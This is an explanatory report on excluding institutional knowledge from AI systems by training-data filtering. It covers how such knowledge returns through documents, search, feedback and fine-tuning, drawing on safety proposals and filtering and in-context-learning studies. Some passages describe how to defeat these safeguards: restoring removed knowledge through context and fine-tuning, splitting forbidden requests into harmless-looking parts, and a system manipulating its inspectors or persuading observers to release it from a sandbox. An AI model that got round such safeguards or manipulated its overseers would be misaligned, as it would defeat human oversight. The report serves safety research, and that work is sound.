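# How AI systems acquire institutional knowledge at runtime: documents, search, task feedback and weight updates

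## What it means to exclude institutional knowledge, and how it can come back

Institutional knowledge is knowledge of how economies, laws, markets, agencies, firms and infrastructure operators work. Large language models learn a great deal of it because their training text is full of statutes, news reports and company filings. Under some proposals for safer AI, developers would train a system on science, mathematics or engineering and leave out most material about people and their institutions, usually by filtering the training data. *Training-time exclusion* means keeping a body of knowledge out of a system in this way.

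After training, the system goes into use and takes in more text. This period is its *runtime*. The system reads documents that people give it, searches the web, receives the files for a job and gets the results of its actions. Its developers may also train it further. Any of these can bring back what the filter removed, so the value of filtering depends as much on what happens after training as on the filter.

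Institutional knowledge ranges from the general to the particular. The concept of a contract, an agreement that a court will enforce, is very general. Many countries have a general rule that public buyers must hold tenders for large purchases, though the thresholds and exceptions vary. The name of the office in a given town that approves permits to draw cooling water from the river is a particular fact. A capable reader can learn what a contract is from a paragraph, but nobody can work out the name of the permit office from physics, because it is recorded only in that town's records. Drexler (2015) makes the same point about vocabulary in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report on limiting what advanced AI systems know. No amount of intelligence can produce a Chinese dictionary without some Chinese to read, and much of the content of academic disciplines depends on history in the same way.

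### Why anyone would withhold it

Withholding institutional knowledge is meant to limit what a system can plan. A system might pursue an outcome its operators would reject, such as more computing time for itself. It can act directly only on what its software connects to. Most larger effects depend on institutions, such as when somebody signs a purchase order, a regulator grants a waiver, or a bank opens an account. A system that does not know how these institutions work has fewer ways to plan actions through them. Drexler argues that a specific plan for acting on the outside world must contain many facts about that world, so a system without those facts does not have such a plan.

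The argument has limits even if the system learns nothing about institutions at runtime. Excluding institutional knowledge reduces the number of plans available to the system but still leaves some, and a dangerous piece of engineering is dangerous even if its designer knows nothing about company law. The exclusion also makes the system less safe in one way, because it can't take care to obey a regulation it doesn't know about.

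### Four proposals, and what their authors foresaw

None of the proposals that come closest excludes institutional knowledge under that name. Each leaves out something broader, or something next door to it.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) proposes keeping nearly all information about us from the first AI systems of human-level and greater intelligence. Researchers would create these systems inside simulated worlds and study them there before deciding whether to let them act on our world. He calls the ideal a "leakproof" singularity, a singularity being an explosive growth in machine intelligence. It requires preventing the systems from escaping and preventing information about us from getting in. A superintelligent system that could read human texts could model our psychology and then behave in whatever way would persuade its observers to release it.

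Chalmers does not think that anyone can fully achieve this. A system could use quirks of the simulated world to infer things about the people who designed it (Eliezer Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" takes this idea much further). A perfectly sealed system would also be useless, because nobody could observe it without letting information out. Chalmers still expects the approach to help with early systems, and one of his closing maxims is "Minimize input". The blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), which reports on the 2009 talk behind the paper, gives a stricter rule, "no external input". The paper's milder wording fits its argument that some input is unavoidable.

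So Chalmers foresaw acquisition at runtime. On his account it is the main way knowledge gets in, and his argument doesn't involve filtering a training corpus. He also saw why the creators would be under pressure to unseal the system. They could connect it to the internet at any time, and he suspects that many of its benefits lie in such access.

Drexler's proposal separates two things that the simulated world seals up together, the ability to learn and the knowledge already held. The "MDL" of his title stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can specify something. He assumes a future in which AI systems can already rewrite other AI systems, and he describes the rewriting as an operation:

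*Improve(base-AI, object-AI, metric) → new AI*

The base-AI does the rewriting, the object-AI is the system it rewrites, and the metric defines what counts as an improvement. Developers would normally choose a metric that rewards greater intelligence. Drexler proposes rewarding a shorter description of the object-AI instead, provided it can still learn a broad range of subjects from a suitable curriculum. Facts lengthen the description and a teacher can supply them later, so the process tends to remove them. He expects the knowledge that must remain to fall within the formal sciences, such as logic, mathematics and statistics. Economics, law, business and public administration are outside that group.

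Developers would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one specialty, using material they have audited. Drexler would use distillation to limit what the system starts with, "knowledge metering" to limit what enters as it learns, and a policy of restarting each task from the same saved state to limit what it keeps. He wants the restarts because, in some domains, the tasks themselves will carry significant information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. He mentions internet access only in one line of a table of topics that need further study.

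This proposal treats runtime more fully than the others. It needs to because a system with little knowledge and a superhuman ability to learn would get the most out of a stray document, so nearly all the safety has to come from the metering and the restarts. Drexler concedes that people may find it extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from input that includes informal knowledge of the world. His further remedy is to distil the specialist again, once it has learned its subject, into a system that no longer learns at all. If that worked, the system could not acquire institutional knowledge at runtime, but it would also lose the ability to read something new and use it straight away, which people now rely on in language models.

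His appendix outlines how this might look for engineering design. One component talks and exchanges sketches with the user, and another turns the result into a formal, essentially physical description of the problem. Only this description goes to the components that generate and test designs. A catalogue stores good designs for reuse. In this arrangement, the client's name and budget would not have to reach the designing components, although the component that talks to the client would still handle them.

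Drexler seems later to have put less weight on keeping AI systems ignorant. According to *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*, he came to argue that a system can have broad world knowledge and still keep a strong and safe focus on one task. His example was translation systems, which contain a great deal of knowledge about the world but only translate. If that is right in general, excluding institutional knowledge is one option among several, perhaps one with large drawbacks.

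In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant discuss a related kind of knowledge, models of what people prefer, approve of or do. Their main argument is that such models can make an AI system's work harder to check by inspection. Suppose a system designs a mass transit network for a city and people check the design before building it. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good to the inspectors is decent evidence of a good design. If it does have one, the design may look good because the system fitted it to the inspectors' judgement. They add that a system with an accurate model of human psychology is only a small change away from one that manipulates people.

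This argument applies well to knowledge of how institutions check things. A tender committee or a permit office checks submissions against written criteria, and a system that has the criteria can write a submission to meet them. The argument applies much less to knowledge of, for example, how a commodity market clears.

Kumar and Garrabrant partly anticipate the problem of systems learning about people at runtime. They write that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal a little about their human origins, and that a puzzle contains information about whoever designed it. They don't discuss search, tools or memory. They think developers should probably decide whether a system will model humans early, when they first conceive of it, and suggest that training in a computer-generated virtual environment would produce fewer human models than training on human text and video. They also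 acknowledge that it is hard to tell a system what one wants from it if it has no model of people.

In 2020 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a version called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which examine what a network computes internally, to make sure the model isn't reasoning about anything else. Such a model should be much less able to trick people. Hubinger expects it to be useful for problems like protein folding but useless for research on aligning AI with human wishes, since that research requires thinking about humans.

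The transparency condition covers more than a data filter does, because good enough tools could in principle catch a forbidden subject that reached the model after training. Hubinger did notice one way around the sandbox. A model that considers only what is inside it could still build another model that considers what is outside. He does not discuss documents, search or memory in his account of STEM AI, perhaps only because language models did not routinely browse the web or operate other software in 2020.

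His word "abstract" also obscures a difficulty, since a real engineering job has a client, a site and a deadline that an abstract heat-transfer problem lacks.

### An assistant that designs heat exchangers

Suppose a company builds an assistant to design heat exchangers, devices such as car radiators and power-station condensers that pass heat from one fluid to another without mixing them. The company trains the assistant on text about physics and materials and filters out economics, law and organisations. Some text is hard to classify. A pressure-vessel code, for example, is a set of formulas for wall thickness and in many places also a legal requirement. Suppose the filter works anyway, as experiments on filtering out hazardous biology suggest it sometimes can.

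What the assistant learned in training is stored in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. When it answers, it also uses its *context*, which is all the text it can read at that point, including instructions, attached files, search results and its own earlier steps. A model can apply a rule it first encounters in its context without any change to its weights. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and it causes most of the problems for training-time exclusion.

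The software around the model can add to the context. In *retrieval*, a program searches a collection of documents and adds matching passages to the context. In a *tool call*, the model writes a request in a fixed format, for example for a web search or a flow simulation, and the software carries it out and returns the result. An *agent loop* repeats this cycle, sometimes for hundreds of steps, adding each result to the context for the model to use in writing its next step. The context normally disappears when the job ends, unless the system has *persistent memory*, which is notes or records that the software saves and loads for later jobs. *Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights by training it further on new examples.

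Institutional knowledge can reach the heat-exchanger assistant by five channels.

| Channel | What might arrive | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied documents | A guide to public procurement, which a user attaches because the client is a city | Until the job ends, or longer with persistent memory |
| Search | The water authority's web page on cooling-water permits | Until the job ends, or longer with persistent memory |
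| Task files | A datasheet with the client's name, the site, a delivery date and a line for an inspector's signature | Until the job ends, or longer with persistent memory |
| Feedback | Refusals of every design above a certain price | Builds up over a long run, and across runs with persistent memory |
| Weight updates | Fine-tuning on a firm's past projects, correspondence included | Until further training overwrites it |

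The software handles both supplied documents and task files as text, but people send them for different reasons. A user attaches the procurement guide so that the assistant will learn about procurement. People send a datasheet for other purposes, so they are unlikely to check what the assistant learns from it about organisations. Feedback can reveal institutional facts without mentioning institutions. If the client refuses one design after another above the same price, the assistant has evidence of a spending limit, though not necessarily of the statute that set it. Persistent memory is not a separate channel, because it only retains information that arrived by another route. This retention is the part of the problem that Drexler's restarts address.

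### Excluded from what?

A company that says "We excluded institutional knowledge" may therefore mean that it excluded the knowledge from the weights, or from everything the running system can use.

A claim that the weights exclude institutional knowledge covers a single file. Examiners can test it by questioning the model without documents, and the result holds until someone trains the model again. A claim about the running system must also cover every document store, search tool and memory file that anyone later connects to the model, and every new round of training. Many of these will belong to customers, and the developer may never see them. The company could truthfully make the claim about the weights on the day of release, and customers could still be using the assistant to prepare tenders within the week.

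Excluding institutional knowledge from the weights can still be useful. A model that has never learned the concept of a legal obligation may misread a procurement guide placed in its context. Unlike recall from the weights, looking things up takes steps, and a search for a permit officer's name leaves a log entry that a supervisor can read.

These advantages probably differ by level. Lacking a general concept might hamper the assistant across many tasks, or a single paragraph might be enough to supply it. The filter may have made very little difference with the permit office, because a model trained without the filter would quite likely have had to look that up too.

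## Removing knowledge from training data and supplying it again in a document

To measure how much knowledge a document restores, researchers need two models that differ only in whether their training text covered a subject. They can then ask both models the same questions, with and without the document. Few groups outside the large AI companies train models from scratch, because it is so expensive. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained such models for *Deep Ignorance*, which studied biology relevant to biological weapons, a subject far from economics and law. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

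The researchers were concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers can't monitor how people use these models, and a little fine-tuning removes the usual safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests. The researchers expected a model that had never learned the dangerous subject to be much harder to misuse.

### Filtering a subject out of 400 million documents

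The team started with about 410 million web documents, or 500 billion *tokens* (words and pieces of words). A shorter phase, called annealing, followed on 50 billion tokens of selected text, much of it scientific. They filtered all this text in two stages.

In the first stage, a program searched every document for terms on a list of forbidden terms. To build the list, the team used an existing language model to extract technical vocabulary from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had marked as relevant to biological threats. The team kept a term only if such papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection that also held ordinary biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". About 92% of the web documents passed and went into the training set without further review.

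Documents with two or more listed terms could go on to the second stage, a small language model fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents to recognise the unwanted knowledge. The team preferred losing harmless text to letting unwanted text through, so it removed a document if this classifier gave any part of it more than about a 1% probability of containing that knowledge. Running both stages over all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

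They then trained one model on the unfiltered text and several on filtered versions. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter drops every document with two or more listed terms, without using the classifier. The weak filter handles the web text the same way but uses the classifier on the annealing text, where it removes about half as many documents as the strong filter.

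The team tested with WMDP-Bio, a public set of about 1,270 four-option questions. The questions cover fairly harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge, so researchers can publish their results. Models can answer many of them using shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models all got the same 405 questions right from the options alone. The team dropped those 405. They also ran a completion test, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the team checks which answer it assigns the highest probability.

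| Model | Web documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, completion | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | none | none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores 25% on both biology tests, so the filtered models were at about chance on the completion questions. They still scored nine or ten points above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because models pick up habits for spotting the right option. Filtering removed roughly a tenth of the training data but hardly changed the models' general ability. In its blog post about the work, *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI writes that this surprised the group, who came to think that people are more likely to filter too little than too much.

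The team also tried to put the knowledge back into the weights by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens from the papers behind the benchmark. Scores rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text made no difference to the filtered models, although it quickly undid the safeguards the team had added to other models after training.

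O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, since anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more. They expect good data to be the limiting factor, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That limit offers little protection for institutional knowledge, because statutes, procurement guides and company filings are public and plentiful, and most firms have years of their own correspondence.

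### Giving the filtered models the answer

The models had so far worked *closed-book*, without any document that contained the answer. For an *open-book* test, the team took the abstracts of 1,000 of the biology papers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each. Every model answered each question twice, once without the abstract and once with it in the context.

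The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract and nearly matched the unfiltered model with it. Filtering had kept the knowledge out of the weights but did very little to stop the models from using it when the abstract supplied it. EleutherAI suggests that the best performance may draw on both the weights and the context, which would explain why the filtered models still scored slightly lower.

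This is strong evidence that the models can look up answers in a document, but much weaker evidence that they can use the knowledge skillfully. O'Brien and colleagues describe the questions as trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract. Their instructions to Claude asked for challenging questions that require deep understanding and solid background knowledge, so the set may include both easy and hard questions. Even so, every answer was in the abstract, the models only had to choose among four options, and nothing in the context was irrelevant or misleading. EleutherAI compares the test to a search system that always finds the right page.

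A comparable task for the assistant that designs heat exchangers would be to find, in a procurement guide, the contract value above which a city must hold a tender. To write a winning bid, however, the assistant would have to combine many passages and notice the guide's unstated assumptions.

The filter removed a specialised part of biology and left most of the rest, so the biology models could read an abstract about a virus with some idea of what a cell or a gene is. An assistant without institutional knowledge might lack comparable background.

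One defence, *circuit breaking*, did hold up against the open-book test. Developers add small sets of weights at several layers of a finished model and train them to keep the network's internal activity unchanged on harmless text. On text about the forbidden subject, they train the weights to move that activity in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that the model can no longer process the text properly. This happens whenever the subject comes up, whether the information comes from the model's original weights or from the context. Models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the abstract was in their context.

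Filtering holds up well against fine-tuning, whereas a little fine-tuning removes circuit breaking. The two therefore work well together, and the combination also did better than either alone when the team put sixteen worked examples in the prompt. None of the defences worked when the team fine-tuned the models on biology papers and also gave them the abstract. This attack requires access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, so a company that offers its model only over the internet can prevent it by not offering fine-tuning.

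Even then, circuit breaking would be awkward to use on knowledge about institutions. A user of a chemistry assistant may never mention a dangerous virus, but a datasheet for a heat exchanger nearly always includes a customer and a delivery date. A model that became incoherent when either was mentioned would be useless for working with datasheets.

### Does a search tool add anything?

O'Brien and colleagues offer two more hopeful readings of the open-book result. One is that a model that has to search for dangerous information gives its user little extra help, because the user could have searched without it. This is a reasonable argument about people who want to misuse a model, although it ignores any help the model gives in understanding the search results. It doesn't address the risk from a system that makes its own plans, because that risk doesn't depend on what a person could have found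 by searching.

Their other suggestion applies better here. A company that keeps its weights private could train a filtered model and store the sensitive material in a separate database that only trusted users could access. The makers of the heat-exchanger assistant could grant access by job, opening a procurement library for a public tender and closing it afterwards. The open-book result supports this approach, because the filtered model works nearly as well as an unfiltered one when it is allowed to read the material. The company would still have to keep institutional material from reaching the model by the many other routes in this field.

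### The argument that no removal is enough

A year earlier, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had argued, without experiments, that this would happen. Their paper, *UnUnlearning*, is about *unlearning*, the removal of knowledge from a trained model by changing its weights. They argue that even perfect unlearning can't stop a model from doing what its developer has forbidden, because a user can reintroduce the knowledge through the context. They call this "ununlearning", and the term also covers supplying knowledge that the model never had. The best result any unlearning method could achieve is a model that never trained on the subject, so an attack that works on such a model also works on imperfectly unlearned ones.

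They explain the mechanism with animals. Suppose a model knows six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. A developer who wants the model to know nothing about tigers can delete the concept of a tiger, but has to keep "big" and "striped" or the model will lose the concept of a zebra too. A user can then define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again.

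Institutional concepts seem to have the same weakness. A tender is a choice among competing offers, made by a rule announced in advance and with a closing date. An engineering model has to rank designs by a stated rule, and it can't do much engineering without some notion of a time limit. These notions must stay, so a user can combine them to explain "tender" in a sentence or two. A particular fact, such as the name of a permit officer, can't be built from notions the model already has, but a user can supply it in a single line.

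The argument holds only to the extent that a model can learn from its context. Shumailov and colleagues assume that a model with the right prompt will behave about as it did before the removal, but acknowledge that models can't solve every task perfectly from a description. The open-book test supports the assumption for simple questions.

They conclude that developers who rely on removal must also filter the model's inputs and outputs for as long as it is in use. They don't expect filtering to work perfectly either, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context. A developer could instead leave the knowledge in and train the model to treat some of it as off limits. The developer would then have to foresee the harmful uses, and users may be able to get around the restriction by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. A malicious user can also learn from a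 refusal which recipes are worth looking for.

Shumailov and colleagues consider an adversary who knows what the developer removed and tries to put it back. Institutional knowledge can be supplied again without any bad intentions. An employee who attaches the procurement guide is doing their job, and an input filter that blocked the guide would block legitimate work.

### Removing words instead of documents

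O'Brien and colleagues kept or discarded whole documents. This is crude when only a few sentences of an otherwise useful document contain the unwanted knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of related biology.

A classifier marks each token in the training text as medical or not, using the words on both sides, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of treating the tokens marked as medical. In *loss masking*, the model reads them as context but is not trained to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces them, so the model never sees them.

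They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the one trained with token removal using less than 1/7,000 of the computation, and the one trained with document filtering using about 1/30. Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew.

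Token filtering was also more precise. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At settings that harmed medical ability equally, the token filter consistently did less harm to ability in biology. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical examination questions, with no noticeable loss in science outside biology and medicine or in other subjects. Another language model judged their free-form answers to health questions to be at least ten times less correct than those of the unfiltered model, though document filtering had a milder effect.

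It was also harder to restore the filtered knowledge to the token-filtered models by fine-tuning. A model trained with removal needed 13 times as many tokens to gain medical ability as a model treated with a leading unlearning method needed to regain it.

Rathi and Radford ran no open-book test, so their results don't show whether the more thorough filter would also have made documents less useful. It may have, because when the prompt contained medical words, the filtered models repeated them in their answers but almost always used them wrongly. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. However, these were small models responding to short questions, so the result may not hold for a large model with a good guide to read. Rathi and Radford cite the Deep Ignorance result and advise developers not to rely on filtering alone.

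Rathi and Radford trained the filtered models to decline medical questions and answer others. The models filtered by token removal learned this better than the unfiltered model did, refusing twice as often on new medical questions without refusing much else. The models filtered by document confused medical questions with others and refused many ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that a model with token removal can distinguish the kinds of text it trained on from the kinds it didn't. It was poor at distinguishing topics within medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. If the same holds for institutional knowledge, an operator could probably teach an assistant without that knowledge to decline legal questions in general, but would find it harder to have it discuss safety regulations while avoiding tendering rules.

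### Whether institutions can be filtered at all

The examples so far come from biology and medicine, which are well suited to filtering. O'Brien and colleagues think this partly explains why their filter worked. Other researchers who filtered toxic language out of training text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or readiness to comply with harmful requests.

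Institutional knowledge only partly fits that description. The rules for awarding a water contract in one country are precise, and few documents contain them. But a model can learn that a boss may overrule an employee, or that officials expect forms to be complete, from novels, advice columns and complaints about parking fines. Some of what it learns is closer to a tendency than a fact, such as deferring to an official or haggling over a price.

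The list of forbidden terms would be hard to draw up because the everyday vocabulary of institutions consists of words like "order", "office", "charge" and "approve", which appear everywhere and often mean something else. "Filoviruses", by contrast, rarely appears outside a narrow literature. A list of specialised legal terms would catch statute books but miss text about everyday matters such as parking fines.

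Documents also mix subjects, which led to some of the biology filter's mistakes. It removed a news report on oil prices that explained how a group of exporting countries might change its production plans because of a new Covid variant. It also removed an encyclopedia entry on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. A filter for institutions would face this overlap far more often. A typical paper on heat transfer acknowledges its funding agency and lists its authors' employers, and a patent is both a technical description and a legal claim.

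A token filter could remove the funding note from the heat-transfer paper and keep the physics, but it would need good labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their classifier's labels, filtering became much less effective, and the first few errors weakened it most. If the model is large enough, removing anything doubtful makes up for a poor classifier, but the model then learns other material less well. People would disagree about borderline text such as a pressure-vessel code, so a classifier trained on their judgements would be inconsistent about it too.

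*Residual leakage*, the share of excluded material that gets through a filter, matters a great deal because models can learn from small amounts of text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from the occasional French phrase quoted in them. Scattered remarks about invoices and permits could similarly teach a model something about commerce.

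Institutional facts have leaked into a model whose training data was filtered by date rather than for such facts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a language model trained on English text from before 1931. Its developers used a classifier to catch documents with signs of a later date, but when a user asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what laws he had signed, talkie's answer included Franklin D. Roosevelt and parts of the New Deal, his programme of economic reforms. Levine and colleagues attribute this knowledge to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. Knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War also leaked into the larger model.

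Levine and colleagues report that such leaks can arise when modern documents have the wrong date in their records, or when old books include a later editor's introduction or footnotes. The researchers also found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages tends to insert modern facts into the text.

Talkie's answer was poor on details, dating both the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, though Congress passed them in 1933. So a leak of this kind may leave a model with a general idea of an institution but unreliable knowledge of its details. This is worse for someone relying on the filter than the reverse would be, because details are the easiest thing for a document to supply.

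The talkie filter was fairly simple, and its makers are working on better classifiers, so the leak doesn't prove that filtering must fail. But filtering out institutional knowledge would be harder, because no equally definite sign marks a sentence as institutional. The talkie filter had to separate texts from before 1931 from later ones, and a mention of President Roosevelt's laws shows that a text is later.

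Researchers have also tried to remove knowledge of economics and law directly, through unlearning rather than filtering. O'Brien and colleagues mention that the WMDP team ran unlearning experiments on both subjects and published collections of text for the purpose. The Deep Ignorance pipeline used those collections for the opposite purpose, as training examples of text its classifier should keep.

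If a developer built a filter to remove institutional knowledge, it would probably work best on particular facts, which appear in few documents and have distinctive names, and worst on general concepts such as obligation, authority and price. But a single page can restore the facts, and the model would use the general concepts to interpret that page. An ordinary filter would therefore tend to produce a model that can't state the procurement thresholds from memory but can readily interpret a document that contains them.

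Larger models may make this harder still. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but their largest model was small, and they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a forbidden subject from the few samples the filter misses, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool. They still expect filtering to be useful in that case, because a model that lacks knowledge of a subject will have to reason about it at length before acting, and that reasoning gives a monitor much more evidence than the user's question alone.

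## Learning an unfamiliar legal or commercial system from documents in the prompt

Answering a question from a rule book is harder than the open-book biology test, where the abstract always contained the answer. Suppose a user attaches a foreign customs code and asks the heat-exchanger assistant how much duty will be due on a shipment. The people who wrote the code knew nothing about the shipment, so no sentence in it gives the amount, and the assistant has to work it out from the rules.

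Getting from the code to the amount takes roughly four steps. The model has to *locate* the relevant provisions. It has to *bind* their terms to the case, for example by deciding which crates count as "equipment". It has to *combine* the provisions, which includes working out which one takes precedence when two apply. Then it has to *carry out* the procedure, doing the arithmetic and completing the form as the code requires.

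### A tariff rule with an exception

Suppose the customs code of an invented country runs to sixty pages, with these five articles scattered through it:

- **Article 2.** The declared value of goods is their price plus the cost of carrying them to the border.
- **Article 4.** Imported goods pay a duty of 12% of their declared value.
- **Article 9.** Equipment for a public waterworks pays 4% instead.
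- **Article 31.** Article 9 does not cover spare parts.
- **Article 40.** An importer who claims the Article 9 rate must write "W9" in box 6 of the declaration. Otherwise the whole shipment pays the Article 4 rate.

A public waterworks orders heat exchangers for 90,000 crowns and spare gaskets for 18,000. Carriage to the border costs 10,000 for the exchangers and 2,000 for the gaskets, so their declared values are 100,000 and 20,000. The duty is 4,000 on the exchangers and 2,400 on the gaskets, which are taxed at the higher rate. The correct answer is a total duty of 6,400 crowns, with "W9" in box 6.

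A typical wrong answer is 4,800 crowns. The model finds Article 9 because the user mentioned a waterworks, and applies 4% to the whole shipment. Nothing in the question pointed to Article 31. Errors at the other steps give different amounts:

| Step | Error | Duty in crowns |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | The model overlooks Article 31 | 4,800 |
| Bind | The model takes "declared value" to mean the price alone | 5,760 |
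| Combine | The model thinks the gaskets disqualify the whole shipment from the 4% rate | 14,400 |
| Carry out | The model calculates 6,400 but leaves box 6 empty | 14,400, once customs sees the form |

### CL-bench

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, built the benchmark CL-bench to measure how well models learn from material like this. It has 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. A context averages about 10,400 tokens, and the longest reach 65,000. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

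The experts kept the material new to the models in three ways. They invented some of it, including new financial instruments and the whole legal system of a fictional country, with its own precedents. They altered real documents so that a model relying on its training would give wrong answers. They also used very recent or obscure material, such as manuals for new products. To check that this had worked, the team gave GPT-5.1, the best model they tested, 1,000 of the tasks without their contexts, and it solved 0.9% of them.

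In this test, everything a model needs is already in the context. Many other tests require the model to fetch information with tools. Dou and colleagues include τ-bench, which tests agents that deal with users and tools, in this group. They point out that when a model fails such a test, it is rarely clear whether it retrieved the wrong material or couldn't learn from what it retrieved.

Experts also wrote 31,607 yes-or-no checks, about 17 per task, and an answer that fails any check fails the task. GPT-5.1 marks the answers. Its verdicts agreed with those of two other models more than 90% of the time, and people who reviewed 100 of its markings found over 90% of them accurate. This is good for an automatic marker, but models solve so few of the tasks that even a small share of wrong verdicts could move a score by several points.

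| Kind of task | Example | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with specialist knowledge | Deciding a case under a fictional country's law | 18% | 25.3% |
| Applying a system of rules | Interpreting a regulation, playing an invented game | 17% | 23.7% |
| Following a procedure | Troubleshooting from a product manual | 19% | 23.8% |
| Discovering laws and simulating systems | Working out a physical constant from measurements | 12% | 18.1% |
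| All tasks | | 17.2% | 23.7% |

The averages combine two kinds of legal task on which the models performed very differently. In the first kind, the context resembles a reference manual, and the model has to find the relevant provisions and apply them. Every model solved more than 29% of these tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. In the second kind, the model has to give legal advice about a complicated situation, which involves identifying the parties, weighing the evidence and reasoning from legal principles. All the models did much worse on these tasks, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower than on the first kind. The heat-exchanger assistant would probably be better at finding a duty rate than at advising a client whether to sue a supplier.

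Models did worst when they had to work out the rules from data. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data but only 16.8% of those based on observational data. A company's purchasing records are more like observational data. If the result carries over, a model would find it harder to use those records to work out how the company chooses suppliers than to learn this from its purchasing handbook. The result may not carry over, though, because some of the tasks concern subjects like the path of an electron in a magnetic field.

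### How the models failed

Dou and colleagues sorted the failed answers by type of error, with many answers showing more than one type. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failed answers involved ignoring something in the context, 60% to 66% involved misusing something in it, and 33% to 46% had format errors. These types match the four steps only loosely. A model that ignores Article 31 has failed to locate it, while misuse covers mistakes in both binding and combining. Better models tended to ignore less of the context, but misuse was about as common in the best models as in the worst.

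One task used the manual for an invented drone delivery service. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous material and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command. It also had to write a plan that followed the manual, but it left out the required request for airspace clearance. It didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination either, though the user had given both. The answer passed two of the four checks used to grade it.

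Scores also fell as contexts got longer. Most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. GPT-5.1 scored highest on these longer tasks, at 16.2%. Dou and colleagues suggest that scores fell because long documents contain more to learn and because models lose track of details in them. Both problems would affect an assistant reading a procurement code, which can run to hundreds of pages.

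### Results from newer models and methods

The ten models date from 2025, and their makers have since replaced most of them, so the scores are a better guide to how models fail than to how often the latest ones do. But newer models don't always score higher. GPT-5.2 scored 5.6 points below GPT-5.1, partly because it often broke explicit constraints in the context.

*CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion benchmark from the same Tencent and Fudan group, tests later models on 405 tasks based on group chats, meeting transcripts, scattered notes and activity logs. When it came out in April 2026, GPT-5.4 did best of the ten models, solving 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. BestHub's blog post *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 22.2% in a later round.

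These contexts are everyday rather than legal, but much of what people know about how their firm works is also in chats and meeting notes. In group chats, the models often confused who was who. An assistant with the same weakness might read a long email thread and still not know which manager can approve a purchase. The group found no strong link between the length of these contexts and the solve rate, so how disordered a context is may matter as much as how long it is.

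On CL-bench itself, Zhong, Li and colleagues reported 28.1% in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) and described it as the best result so far. They achieved it by changing how they used GPT-5.1. Newer models may well do better, with or without the same method.

Zhong and colleagues distinguished two kinds of check in the benchmark. A *content* check concerns what the answer states, such as the rate of duty. A *specification* check concerns a local rule about how to answer or act, such as writing "W9" in box 6. They classed 55.4% of the checks as specification, 22.6% as content and the rest as ambiguous. Only 23.3% of the specifications could be inferred from the user's question, but 95.5% could be traced to the context.

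This may explain why searching the context better did not help. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve existing methods, including several that pick out relevant passages and several that have the model criticise its own answer. None scored more than 0.8 points above giving GPT-5.1 the whole context, and most scored below it. In the customs code, a search for "waterworks" would return Article 9 but could easily miss Article 31, which doesn't contain the word.

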